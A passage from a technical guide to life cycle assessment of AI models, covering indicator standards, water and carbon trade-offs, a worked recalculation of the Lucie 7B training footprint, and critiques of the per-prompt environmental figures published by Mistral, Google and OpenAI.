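
Keeping the servers for six years instead of four would cut depletion by about 32%, carbon by 11% and primary energy by less than 1%. An assessor who reported only primary energy would therefore conclude that hardware lifetime hardly matters. Lowering PUE from 1.25 to 1.10 would cut primary energy by about 12% but depletion by less than 1%.

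### What AFNOR and ETSI ask for

AFNOR ranks its indicators by priority.

| Priority | Indicators |
|---|---|
| High | Climate change; depletion of minerals and metals; primary energy; electricity use |
| Medium | Water; acidification; fine particles; ionising radiation |
| Low | Toxicity to humans; toxicity to freshwater life |

The ranking mostly reflects data availability. AFNOR gave high priority to indicators with public data, so a low priority does not mean that the harm is small. The reference to ocean acidification in AFNOR's list and Ecolab's English summary is misleading, because the prescribed method measures the acidification of land and fresh water by air pollution.

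ITU Recommendation L.1801 and its European equivalent, ETSI ES 204 135, require fewer indicators than AFNOR's rules. Only climate change is mandatory, so a study that counts only carbon can comply. ITU and ETSI leave the other categories to the assessor, though they recommend a broad set and suggest land, water and resource use. The rules also differ on how to count carbon from electricity: AFNOR prefers location-based emission factors, while ITU and ETSI prefer market-based ones. A data centre that buys wind power certificates could therefore get very different results under each.

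### Moving Moshi

López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated what running the hardware for Moshi would have emitted and consumed in six countries. Kyutai actually trained it in France.

| Country | Carbon (tonnes CO₂e) | Water (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 183 | 26.9 |
| France | 213 | 18.5 |
| United States | 2,010 | 13.1 |
| Australia | 2,900 | 16.7 |
| China | 2,900 | 24.9 |
| Poland | 3,200 | 6.9 |

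Moving the work from Sweden to Poland would multiply carbon emissions by 17 but cut water consumption by three-quarters. Sweden and France rely on hydropower and nuclear power, which emit little carbon but consume a lot of water, while Poland burns mostly coal and gas. Lower carbon emissions do not always come with higher water consumption, since France does better than China on both. United Nations University's *Environmental Cost of Artificial Intelligence* states that low-carbon electricity does not automatically have a small water or land footprint.

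Litres are also a crude measure, because consuming water does more harm where it is scarce. AFNOR's water indicator, AWARE, weights each cubic metre by local scarcity. If a litre counted more than four times as much in Poland as in Sweden, Poland would have the higher water impact as well as the higher carbon emissions.

### On-site and off-site water

Most of the water in the table never passes through a data centre. On-site water evaporates in the data centre's cooling system. Off-site water evaporates at the power stations that supply it, or from the reservoirs behind their dams. The calculation is

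water = (on-site litres per kWh × computing electricity) + (grid litres per kWh × total electricity)

The first factor is called water usage effectiveness (WUE). For Moshi, the result is

(0.25 × 4.19 million) + (3.34 × 5.23 million) = 1.05 million + 17.5 million litres

The study's text and factors confirm that power stations account for about 94% of the water, although a table in its appendix swaps the two results. Counting only on-site water would have made the figure 18 times smaller. At a data centre with a nearly closed cooling system and a WUE of 0.01, on the same grid and with the same PUE, counting only on-site water would make it about 400 times smaller. Fernandez and colleagues cite this difference in boundaries as one reason why published water estimates for language models, including Google's, differ by orders of magnitude.

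On-site water figures alone can also lead to bad decisions about cooling. Suppose evaporative cooling adds one litre of on-site water consumption per kilowatt-hour of computing but lowers PUE from 1.4 to 1.1. The 0.3 kWh saved avoids about 1.5 litres of consumption at Swedish power stations but only 0.3 litres at Polish ones. Total water consumption therefore falls in Sweden and rises in Poland, while carbon emissions fall in both.

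AFNOR asks for both on-site and off-site water figures as a minimum, with on-site water calculated monthly and, where possible, broken down by source of withdrawal, such as groundwater or rain. Assessors should keep the two figures separate even when they also give a total, because on-site water comes from a known local supply. Off-site water is harder to measure because, as ITU and ETSI note, the assessor needs to know which power stations were running at the time. Most assessors therefore use national averages.

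### Biodiversity

Shi and Ding estimated how much damage running language models does to ecosystems. Their functional unit is one completed request of a given type, served at a given rate and within limits on delay. One example is a summary from a system that handles 12 requests a second, produces the first token within two seconds and takes at most 150 milliseconds for each later token.

They ran open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia GPU, sampled the power every 25 milliseconds and divided the energy by the number of requests completed on time. They calculated nine midpoint indicators, including warming, water consumption and acidification, from the electricity and a share of the GPU's production, transport and disposal. They then multiplied each indicator by its ReCiPe factor and added up the damage.

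The damage per request is tiny, but at 100 trillion tokens a day, close to the traffic Google reported in May 2026, it adds up to about 0.85 species·yr per year, or the local loss of one species for ten months. On the average US grid, warming accounts for 89% of the damage, which implies emissions of roughly 270,000 tonnes of CO₂e a year. These estimates are rough because the measurements come from GPUs running at their most efficient load, exclude the servers' processors and memory, and cover different models and chips from Google's.

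Running the hardware, including its electricity use, caused over 95% of the damage. The finding that hardware production matters little is less certain, because the formula for manufacturing covers only chip factories and omits mining, circuit boards and mechanical parts.

Of four places compared, Norway had the lowest carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour, the United Kingdom the lowest water consumption and France the least ecosystem damage (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ species·yr, against 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in Norway). The ranking for ecosystem damage depends on the time horizon. Over 20 years, ReCiPe assigns almost no ecosystem damage to water consumption, and Norway has the least damage. Over 100 years, the factor for water consumption is about 22,000 times higher, which raises the damage attributed to Norway's hydropower, and France has the least. Over 1,000 years, warming accounts for nearly all the damage on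 the US grid, and Norway again has the least.

Choosing a location by its biodiversity impact often leads to the same choice as using carbon, although the agreement varies by hour. In one sample of four days, the two indicators led to different choices 51% of the time, but the median across 256 combinations of dates was 18%.

Shi and Ding also divided the damage by a quality score between 0 and 1. For everyday chat, models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters often did best within families of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Reasoning versions gave better answers on a knowledge test, but often not by enough to offset the damage from their much longer output. Like energy per correct answer, this measure does not count any harm that bad answers do.

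### Impacts that few studies count

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) covers a decade of models and finds that carbon emissions and metal depletion from training have increased. It leaves out water, ecosystem destruction, and pollution from mining and disposal. Such gaps are typical. According to Fernandez and colleagues, model developers have begun to report energy and carbon, but largely not the impacts further down the chain.

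Chip factories use fluorinated gases, many of which warm the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide per kilogram. A good carbon figure for hardware includes them. López-Rauhut and colleagues consider these gases a main reason why hardware accounts for 33% of Moshi's carbon but only 2% of its primary energy. France's low-carbon electricity probably explains more of this gap than the gases do, since hardware's share of the carbon would fall to 3% on the Polish grid. Carbon figures don't measure the toxicity of PFAS, a group of fluorinated chemicals that persist in the environment. Fernandez and colleagues list PFAS among the flows an inventory could include. They recommend converting inventories into impacts such as ozone depletion and harm to health with TRACI, a set of factors from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

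The Moshi study's total of 18.5 million litres of water is an underestimate because it leaves out the water used to make chips. López-Rauhut and colleagues expect this amount to be considerable, but they lacked the expertise to apply existing factory studies to individual components.

The data are best for carbon and electricity, because assessors can meter the electricity and look up the grid's emissions. Water factors are less reliable. The source behind the Moshi figures treats wind and solar power as consuming no water, while other sources do not. Depletion figures depend on how well assessors know which metals the hardware contains. Toxicity figures are the least certain. The developers of USEtox, the model AFNOR prescribes, estimate that its factors for toxicity to freshwater life are precise to within a factor of 10 to 100, so a 30% difference between two systems is not meaningful.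 The harm from air pollution depends on how many people live downwind, which a national average cannot capture. An assessor who lacks data for an indicator should explain in which direction it might change the conclusion.

### One score or several

A buyer choosing between two bids may want to merge the indicators into a single score. The usual method divides each result by a reference value, such as one person's yearly impact (normalisation), and then multiplies it by a weight. López-Rauhut and colleagues compare Moshi's impacts with those of a person in France, which are about 8.2 tonnes of CO₂e and 54,000 litres of water a year. These figures are suitable references, and applying them to the relocation exercise gives the following scores.

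| | Sweden | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon, in person-years | 22 | 391 |
| Water, in person-years | 497 | 128 |
| Score with 60% weight on carbon | 212 | 286 |
| Score with 50% weight on carbon | 260 | 259 |
| Score with 40% weight on carbon | 307 | 233 |

The two countries tie when carbon and water have equal weight, and a small change in either direction puts one ahead. The result depends just as much on the reference values. The carbon reference covers everything a person consumes, while the water reference of 54,000 litres is roughly what a person uses at home. If the water reference also included farming and industry and were ten times as large, Sweden would do much better at equal weights, scoring 36 against 202.

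Supporters of single scores can reply that people weigh impacts anyway. A company that publishes only carbon gives every other impact a weight of zero, and a stated set of weights can at least be challenged. But readers who see only the total can't see the trade-off between impacts, and poor data can have a large influence on the score. AFNOR warns that normalisation may exaggerate mineral depletion. ISO 14044 prohibits weighting in studies that support public claims that one product is better than another.

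Endpoints avoid some of this, because species·yr combines warming and water through estimates of physical damage. They still depend on a time horizon, and ecosystem damage excludes human health and metals. An assessor should publish the separate indicators and, if a buyer needs a single score, state the weight at which the ranking changes. The ranking of Sweden and Poland changes when carbon has a weight of 50%. No weight changes the ranking of France and China, because France does better on both indicators.

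## A complete assessment worked through with numbers

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* includes enough data for a reader to redo its arithmetic. The OpenLLM-France consortium trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model on H100 GPUs in the Jean Zay supercomputer. Staff from IDRIS, which runs Jean Zay, and LINAGORA, a founding partner of the consortium, co-wrote the study. They had access to the meters and logs but did not commission an outside review.

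### Goal, functional units and boundary

The goal is to quantify the impact of pre-training Lucie, including a share of the impact of making the supercomputer. The study is attributional and does not rank Lucie against other models.

The first functional unit is an hour of intensive computing on one H100 at IDRIS, including its share of storage, power supply, cooling and manufacturing. The second is the whole pre-training of Lucie. The GPU-hour suits IDRIS, which supplies computing time to many projects, but for Lucie it is only the reference flow.

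Neither unit sets a minimum standard for the model's performance. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to write a stricter one, such as "one open model, trained on equal amounts of French and English, that solves at least 23% of the problems in GSM8K", a set of school mathematics questions. Lucie scored 8.4% after its first training stage and 23.5% after its last, so this unit would exclude a model that had skipped the last stage.

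The boundary runs from data preparation to validation and leaves out the building, staff and inference. The study treats transport as negligible.

The lifetimes are 10 years for computing nodes (servers), 9 for storage, 25 for power equipment and 20 for cooling. The nodes' second life, four years of lighter use, is still a forecast because the H100s arrived in 2024.

### From 364 servers to 21.1 tonnes

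Jean Zay's H100 partition, which trained Lucie, has 364 nodes with four GPUs each. Making a node emits 1,400 kg of CO₂e for the server and 4 × 164 kg for the GPUs, or 2,056 kg in total. For 364 nodes, that comes to 748 tonnes, or 74.8 tonnes a year when spread over ten years. The same calculation applies to the other equipment.

Annual emissions from electricity can be calculated without assuming a lifetime for the hardware. The partition uses 8,512 MWh a year for computing and storage, plus 1,787 MWh for cooling and power losses. IDRIS metered 273 days of 2025 and scaled the result to a year. At 21.7 g of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour, the total of 10,299 MWh emits 223.5 tonnes of CO₂e a year.

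Researchers used about 11.39 million GPU-hours in the year, and Lucie took 574,564 of them, or 5.04%. Dividing each yearly emissions figure by 11.39 million gives the emissions per GPU-hour, and multiplying that result by 574,564 gives Lucie's share.

| Item | Total (t CO₂e) | Life (years) | Per year (t) | Per GPU-hour (g) | Lucie (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing nodes | 748 | 10 | 74.8 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
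| Storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Power equipment | 268 | 25 | 10.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cooling equipment | 612 | 20 | 30.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Refrigerant leaks and diesel | | | 18.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Electricity | | | 223.5 | 19.6 | 11.3 |
| **Total** | | | **417.7** | **36.7** | **21.1** |

(The last column adds up to 21.0 because of rounding. The study prints 417.5 tonnes for the yearly total, which makes no difference to the result.)

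The first five rows come to 194.2 tonnes a year, or 46% of the total. The study calls this share "manufacturing", although it includes the leaks and the diesel.

A year earlier, Lucie's developers, Gouvert and colleagues, had published a much lower figure of 12.85 tonnes. They multiplied 500,000 GPU-hours by 25.7 g per GPU-hour, a coefficient from GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing. The later study includes 15% more hours, which accounts for 1.9 of the 8.2 tonnes between the two results. Its higher figure per GPU-hour accounts for the other 6.3 tonnes. Gouvert and colleagues don't list what the 25.7 g covers, but it is close to the 26.2 g for electricity and computing nodes alone, so a narrower boundary may explain much of the gap.

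### Changing one assumption at a time

A sensitivity analysis changes an input and recalculates the total. The study recommends doing this for the lifetimes but does not do it. The table gives the results for the lifetimes and several other inputs.

| Change | Lucie (t CO₂e) |
|---|---|
| None | 21.1 |
| Computing nodes last 4 years instead of 10 | 26.7 |
| Computing nodes last 6 years, with no second life | 23.6 |
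| All equipment lasts 3 years less | 24.6 |
| All equipment lasts 3 years more | 19.2 |
| Each GPU embodies 270 kg instead of 164 kg | 21.8 |
| Corrected refrigerant leaks (20 t a year instead of 15 t) | 21.3 |
| PUE of 1.36 for the whole site instead of 1.21 | 22.5 |
| French electricity at 41 g per kWh | 31.1 |
| Electricity at 400 g per kWh | 218 |
| Shared equipment split across the whole site | 18.2 |

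The first change spreads the nodes' footprint over four years, so they account for 187 tonnes a year instead of 74.8, and the yearly total rises to 530 tonnes. Dividing by 11.39 million GPU-hours gives 46.5 g per GPU-hour, or 26.7 tonnes for Lucie's 574,564 GPU-hours. López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed four years for Moshi's servers, so another assessor might well make the same choice.

Shortening every lifetime by three years adds 3.5 tonnes, while lengthening it by three years saves only 1.9, because the calculation divides by the lifetime. López-Rauhut and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the life and utilisation of Moshi's servers together. Their carbon total rose by 55% with a three-year life at 30% utilisation and fell by 23% with an eight-year life at 100%.

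The electricity factor affects the result more than any assumed lifetime. Both 21.7 g and 41 g are published figures for France in 2024. Replacing the lower with the higher adds 10 tonnes and cuts the manufacturing share from 46% to 32%, even though the training is unchanged. A reader should check which factor was used before quoting the finding that manufacturing and operation contribute almost equally.

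On a grid at 400 g CO2e per kWh, electricity accounts for 4,120 tonnes of CO2e a year, and Lucie's total rises to about 218 tonnes. The manufacturing share drops below 5%. Cutting the life of the nodes to four years would then add less than 3%, compared with 27% in France.

The last row tests the allocation. The study assigns the storage, power and cooling equipment, the leaks and the diesel to the H100 partition. But the power and cooling figures are older than the partition, and the site has other partitions. If all of these items serve the whole site, the H100 partition should carry only 53% of them, which is its share of the electricity for computing and storage. Its yearly total would fall by 56 tonnes, and Lucie's share would be 18.2 tonnes. IDRIS could settle the question with an equipment list.

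### The runs before the final one

The 21.1 tonnes is probably too low by an unknown factor, according to the study, because failed runs and earlier searches for good settings are not counted separately.

One way to estimate the missing part is to borrow a ratio from another project. The final run of Helium, the text model inside Moshi, took 15.5% of the computing spent on Helium. If the same were true of Lucie, its whole development would have emitted

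21.1 / 0.155 = 136 tonnes

Helium is a closer match than Moshi as a whole because it is a fairly standard language model, but the 136 tonnes are still only indicative. The ratio comes from one project at a new laboratory. It is also based on GPU-hours, and emissions per GPU-hour vary between machines. Lucie's developers ran some of their early tests on older A100s.

Other evidence suggests a lower figure for Lucie. Gouvert and colleagues copied the design of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, apart from two dimensions, and adapted training software that earlier projects had already run on Jean Zay. They report that training was stable and needed no intervention. Before the last stage, they tested ten mixtures of data, four with 40 million tokens each and six with 5 billion each. These tests used about 30 billion tokens in total, or 1% of the 3.1 trillion in the main run.

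The 21.1 tonnes may already include some of the missing work. The main run took about 500,000 GPU-hours. At the same speed, the two short stages that followed, of about 5 billion tokens each, would have taken fewer than 2,000 hours. Longer texts slow training, and the 500,000 is rounded, but it is hard to account for another 74,564 hours without some tests or repeated runs. Dividing by 0.155 would count those tests or runs twice.

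The final runs of the first OLMo models took 67% of the electricity, and the same ratio would imply about 31 tonnes for Lucie's development. Development probably emitted between 31 and 136 tonnes, with the lower half of the range more likely. The project's job records would be far better evidence than any ratio borrowed from another project.

### Checking the water

The study reports 76 m³ of on-site water for Lucie, which appears to be about twice the correct figure. The whole Jean Zay site withdraws 3,000 m³ of mains water a year, of which 1,500 m³ evaporates and the rest goes to the sewer. Lucie used 5.04% of the H100 partition's hours, and 5.04% of 1,500 m³ is 76 m³. But the 1,500 m³ cools the entire site, and the H100 partition accounts for only 47% of the site's electricity.

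Dividing by electricity first avoids the mismatch:

1,500,000 litres / 21,864,000 kWh = 0.069 litres per kWh

Lucie's share of the partition's electricity is 5.04% of 10,299 MWh, or about 520 MWh, so it used about 36 m³ of water on site. The 76 m³ figure would be right only if the H100 partition accounted for all the water evaporated at the site.

The study rounds 0.069 to 0.07, calls it the site's water usage effectiveness, and compares it with 0.25 to 0.30 for French data centres in general. That indicator normally divides water use by the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. Calculated that way, Jean Zay's figure would be 0.09, which is still below the French range, but by a slightly smaller margin.

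The study's result leaves out the water used to generate the electricity, although the study quotes a figure of 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour for French power generation from the electricity company EDF. For 520 MWh, that comes to about 450 m³, more than twelve times the corrected on-site figure. With the 3.34 litres per kilowatt-hour that López-Rauhut and colleagues used for France, it would be about 1,740 m³. The choice between these two factors changes the total by nearly 1,300 m³, while correcting the on-site figure removes 40 m³. Water for making the hardware would add to this total.

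### From the training run to one answer

The study leaves inference for a later version, and Gouvert and colleagues had no measurements of it either. A hypothetical service shows how the calculation would continue. Suppose it runs on Jean Zay's H100s, or identical machines, and the functional unit is one answer. If a GPU produces 7,200 answers an hour, each answer emits

36.7 / 7,200 = 0.005 g CO₂e

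Training emitted as much as 21.1 million / 0.0051, or about 4.1 billion answers. Below that number, training outweighs serving. Because both run on the same kind of machine, the emissions per GPU-hour cancel out and the break-even point is simply

training GPU-hours × answers per GPU-hour = 574,564 × 7,200 = 4.1 billion

This point depends entirely on the figure of 7,200, which is a guess. Changing the grid or the hardware lifetime does not move it, provided the change applies to both.

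The software company Red Hat measured the throughput of a similar system for MLPerf, an industry benchmark with rules on accuracy and response time. It ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on a single H100 to summarise news articles. Articles averaged 778 tokens and summaries 73. With requests arriving at random, the GPU generated 5,104 tokens a second, or about 70 summaries. That is roughly 250,000 summaries an hour, 35 times the earlier guess.

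The functional unit changes to one 73-token summary of a 778-token article, to match the measurement. The table also includes a service that gets only a tenth of the traffic its GPUs could handle. Emissions stay at 36.7 g per GPU-hour throughout, which slightly overstates the electricity a lightly loaded GPU uses.

| Answers per GPU-hour | Electricity per answer | CO₂e per answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
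| 7,200 (assumed) | 0.13 Wh | 0.0051 g | 4.1 billion |
| 250,000 (measured, full load) | 0.0036 Wh | 0.00015 g | 144 billion |
| 25,000 (a tenth of full load) | 0.036 Wh | 0.0015 g | 14 billion |

Other measurements suggest that the values in all three rows are possible. In *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), the same Llama model used 0.12 Wh per request when the server handled requests one after another, 0.0096 Wh when it batched a burst of them, and 0.0011 Wh when they arrived at regular half-second intervals. The guess of 7,200 is therefore possible for a badly run server.

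PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital regulation, measured 23 open models on Jean Zay's H100s for its *Etude IA & Environnement*. It then fitted a statistical model in which energy rises in proportion to the number of parameters. This gives about 0.13 Wh per request for a 30-billion-parameter model that doesn't reason at length, and so about 0.03 Wh for one the size of Lucie. These figures cover only the GPUs. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (Yang and Armour, 2026) cites production data from Google in which the total energy of serving was about 1.7 times that of the active chips. Applying that ratio to the Lucie-sized model gives 0.05 Wh, a little above the bottom row of the table.

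Red Hat's figure needs some adjustment before anyone applies it to Lucie. Red Hat stored the model's numbers in 8 bits, which Yang and Armour found saves about a quarter of the GPU energy with no measurable loss in average score. Lucie is somewhat smaller than Llama, which should make it faster. But nobody has shown that Lucie's summaries would pass the benchmark's accuracy rule, and if they don't, Lucie does not deliver the functional unit.

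Suppose the service writes a billion summaries at full load before its operator retires the model. Training contributes 0.021 g to each summary and serving contributes 0.00015 g, so training makes up over 99% of the total. If the serving GPUs drew power from a grid emitting 400 g per kilowatt-hour, serving would emit 0.0015 g per summary and the break-even point would fall from 144 billion summaries to about 14 billion.

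At this scale, it also matters whether the system boundary includes the reader's device. A summary of 73 tokens is about 50 words, which takes 15 seconds to read. A 30-watt laptop uses 0.125 Wh in that time and emits 0.0027 g on the French grid, nearly 20 times as much as generating the summary at full load.

A real service would need its own inventory. Gouvert and colleagues report that Lucie's first commercial deployments use recycled A4000 cards from a company called Exaion and that compressed versions of the model run on desktop computers without a GPU, but the 36.7 g figure doesn't apply to either setup.

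### Reporting the uncertainty

The Lucie study uses a calculation method from Labos 1point5, a French research collective. The method comes with a suggested overall uncertainty of ±20%, which the study mentions but does not apply. Applying it to 21.1 tonnes gives a range of 17 to 25 tonnes. Two of the ordinary changes in the sensitivity table, a four-year life for the nodes and an electricity factor of 41 g, give results outside this range. A percentage like this can describe errors in the data, but not the effect of choosing a different method.

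It helps to report the two kinds separately. For data errors, the assessor estimates an uncertainty for each input and combines them. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose electricity (11.3 tonnes) is uncertain by 10% and everything else (9.8 tonnes) by 40%:

√(1.13² + 3.92²) = 4.1 tonnes, or 19% of the total

The percentages are invented, but they show where better data would help. Perfect electricity data would reduce the error only from 4.1 to 3.9 tonnes, while halving the hardware uncertainty would reduce it to 2.3. Errors that share a cause add up in full. For example, if a database's figure for the carbon from making silicon is too high, the estimates for servers and storage will both be too high.

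Reporting the effect of choices as a range of scenarios is more honest than reporting it as a percentage. A four-year life for the nodes and an electricity factor of 41 g per kilowatt-hour give 37 tonnes. Splitting the shared equipment across the site and using the 2025 electricity factor of 19.6 g give 17 tonnes. These extremes are not equally likely, and averaging them would be meaningless.

PEReN's study is a useful example of how to report measured data. The team repeated one test five times for five models and found that GPU readings were stable but processor readings were not, so it published only the GPU energy and warned that this could leave out up to a third of the total. The omission is acceptable for comparing models, which was PEReN's purpose, but it makes the absolute figures too low. PEReN also gives 95% intervals for its results. Storing models in 8 bits reduced energy use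 by 39% on average, with an interval from 18% to 55%. Reasoning raised energy use by 92% on average, but the interval runs from a 21% decrease to a 348% increase. PEReN calls this increase significant, but readers can see from the published interval that the claim isn't supported.

The main contributors should appear next to the total, in order of size, because they show what an operator could change. The largest contributor is not always the largest source of uncertainty. Storage, for example, accounts for 14% of Lucie's emissions, and its figure is a linear extrapolation from 2020 equipment, so it may deserve more attention than the better-documented GPUs. Two significant figures are enough for any of these numbers. For Lucie, a complete statement could read:

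Pre-training emitted about 21 tonnes of CO₂e. Other reasonable choices of electricity factor, server life and allocation give 17 to 37 tonnes. Electricity accounts for 54%, computing nodes for 18%, storage for 14% and cooling equipment for 7%. The total excludes most earlier experiments, disposal of the hardware, the building, staff and all use of the model.

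## Comparing AI services and checking published figures

In 2025, Mistral AI, Google and OpenAI each published figures for the environmental impact of a single exchange with their chatbots. The highest figure for water is more than 170 times the lowest. Part of that gap comes from differences in method and can be removed with arithmetic, but the companies didn't publish enough to explain the rest.

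### Rules for a fair comparison

ITU and ETSI cover comparisons between an AI system and a non-AI one, and between two AI systems. In both cases, the functional unit must unambiguously define the service that the two systems provide. The assessor must also treat both systems equivalently in performance, system boundary, data quality, allocation and cut-off rules, and report any remaining differences. The functional unit can refer to any function of the product, so an assessor could compare two video-call services on their automatic subtitles alone.

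Each of these conditions can change a result considerably. A model that uses less energy per answer may use more per correct answer. A supplier can halve its hardware figure by assuming that its GPUs last longer or are used more heavily. A supplier that estimates electricity use from rated power may report about 50% more than one that meters similar servers.

Two figures for the same indicator are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) and the Moshi study both give resource depletion in antimony equivalent. But a footnote in the Mistral paper lists conversion factors of 2.35 for gold and 0.000000161 for copper, while the version that AFNOR prescribes uses about 52 and 0.0014. Mistral followed AFNOR's method, so the footnote may be wrong. Until the company clarifies it, its antimony figures can't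 be reliably compared with those of another study.

### Critical review

In a critical review, experts who did not work on an LCA check that its methods are scientifically valid and follow ISO 14044. They also check that the data suit the study's goal, that the conclusions reflect the study's limits, and that the report is transparent. ISO 14044 requires this review for any study meant to support a public claim that one product is better than a competing one. A panel of interested parties must then do the review, with at least three members and an independent chair. For a comparison of chatbots, the panel might include a rival developer and an environmental group, since both would have a motive to look for weak assumptions.

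Under ISO 14040, reviewing a comparison does not mean endorsing it, and reviewers don't judge whether the commissioner chose a sensible goal. A review of one company's study also doesn't make its figures comparable with another company's, because each panel sees only the choices made in one study.

### Mistral's 20.4 kilotonnes

Mistral's study has the strongest outside involvement of the three. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the assessment for Mistral with support from ADEME, according to its publication *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025). Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, audited it. The auditors could see the study itself, but the public announcement contains only selected results.

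Generating a 400-token answer with Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 g of CO₂e, consumes 45 mL of water and depletes resources equivalent to 0.16 mg of antimony. These figures include hardware production but not users' devices. Mistral calls them marginal impacts but doesn't explain whether they include a share of idle capacity.

The total for the Large 2 model is 20.4 kilotonnes of CO₂e, 281,000 m³ of water and 660 kg of antimony equivalent. It is unclear whether this total includes use as well as training, because Mistral AI introduces it as the footprint "of training Mistral Large 2" and then adds "after 18 months of usage". *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials*, a news article, attributes all 20.4 kilotonnes to training, while ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has* attributes them to training plus 18 months of use.

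The second reading fits the evidence better. Willison (2025), in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, a blog post that shares its title with Mistral's, transcribed the company's breakdown by stage:

| Stage | Carbon | Water | Metals and minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data download and storage, developers' laptops | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| Data-centre construction | <1% | <1% | 1.5% |
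| Server production, transport and end of life | 11% | 5% | 61% |
| Running servers for training and inference | 85.5% | 91% | 29% |
| Network traffic | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| End-user equipment | 3% | 2% | 7% |

Users' equipment and request traffic contribute only when people use a model, so if the table divides up the published total, that total has to include some use. But it can't include 18 months of public use, because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, six months before the January 2025 cut-off. The 18 months probably include development, or the use of earlier models.

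Mistral merges training and inference in one row, which Willison found frustrating. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* attributes the whole 85.5% to training, which the table doesn't support. Still, the published figures imply a limit on the share from answers. Without end-user equipment, the metal total is 93% of 660 kg, or about 614 kg. At 0.16 mg per answer, that is enough for

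614 kg / 0.16 mg = 3.8 billion answers

At 1.14 g each, the answers would emit about 4,400 tonnes, or a fifth of the total. Creating the model would account for about three-quarters or more. This estimate assumes that the per-answer figures are typical of the whole period and use the same antimony factors as the total. If the per-answer figures leave out idle capacity, inference could account for a larger share.

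The AI and climate researcher Sasha Luccioni compared the three companies in Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* and found that Mistral's report omitted total energy and total carbon. Mistral did publish a carbon total for one model, so the carbon criticism is fair only if it refers to the whole company. The missing energy figure is the more serious gap. Mistral used location-based electricity factors but published neither the factors nor the kilowatt-hours, so nobody can recalculate the 1.14 g for another grid.

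### Google's median prompt

Google has published much more about its method. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power of the servers behind the Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

| Component | Wh |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
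| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overheads | 0.02 |

The count also includes small supporting models, such as those that route prompts. It leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside the data centre. To show the effect of a narrower boundary, the researchers counted only the active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, which gave 0.10 Wh for the same service. Elsewhere, two published benchmarks of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave roughly 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference.

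The carbon figure is 0.03 g. About 0.01 g of this comes mainly from making the hardware, and the rest is calculated using a market-based factor of 94 g per kilowatt-hour, whereas the location-based factor is 345 g. The water figure, 0.26 mL, covers on-site cooling but excludes water used at power stations. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) found that only Meta, among the large technology companies it compared, disclosed the water used to generate its electricity.

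Luccioni also criticised Google for not explaining what a median query looks like. The method makes this worse. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, rather than the median of individual prompts. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a light model that averages 0.24 Wh and 40% to a reasoning model that averages 3 Wh. The published median would be 0.24 Wh and the mean 1.34 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss over 80% of the energy. The researchers chose the median because a few very demanding prompts distort the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt but not for estimating a total.

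"Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale" reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year to 0.24 Wh in May 2025, which implies almost 8 Wh in May 2024. It attributes most of the fall to better models. With this method, however, the median can also drop suddenly when a lighter model starts serving the middle prompt, even if the heavier models use as much energy as before. Because the figure can change this much in a year, figures from different years are a poor basis for comparing companies. The 0.24 Wh figure was already more than 18 months old in December 2026.

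Google conducted the study itself, without the kind of independent audit that Mistral commissioned. The study also names one serving computer as its functional unit, although the computer is part of the reference flow and the study reports every result per prompt.

### OpenAI's average query

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of energy and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) of water. The United Nations University report *A Data Driven Look at AI's Growing Environmental Footprint* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how it calculated these figures. Nobody outside the company knows whether "query" includes images or long reasoning, or whether the energy figure includes idle machines and cooling.

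Dividing OpenAI's water figure by its energy figure gives 0.94 litres per kilowatt-hour, a little below Google's 1.15 for on-site cooling. The Moshi study's results for the United States imply about 2.3 litres per kilowatt-hour at the power stations alone. If OpenAI's servers run on an ordinary American mix of electricity, its figure therefore probably covers only on-site water.

### A disclosure from 2026

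Newer disclosures can be more specific. Berget AI, a Swedish company that runs open models for customers, gives figures for one request in *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026). The request, to the model Kimi K3, has 5,000 input and 387 output tokens and uses about 4 Wh. It emits 0.38 g of CO₂e in Sweden, 89% of it from hardware production, and 3.2 g in Texas, 90% from electricity. The figures exclude training. Researchers from the Stockholm Environment Institute and two non-profit organisations helped develop the method, so they aren't independent reviewers, but anyone can inspect the code.

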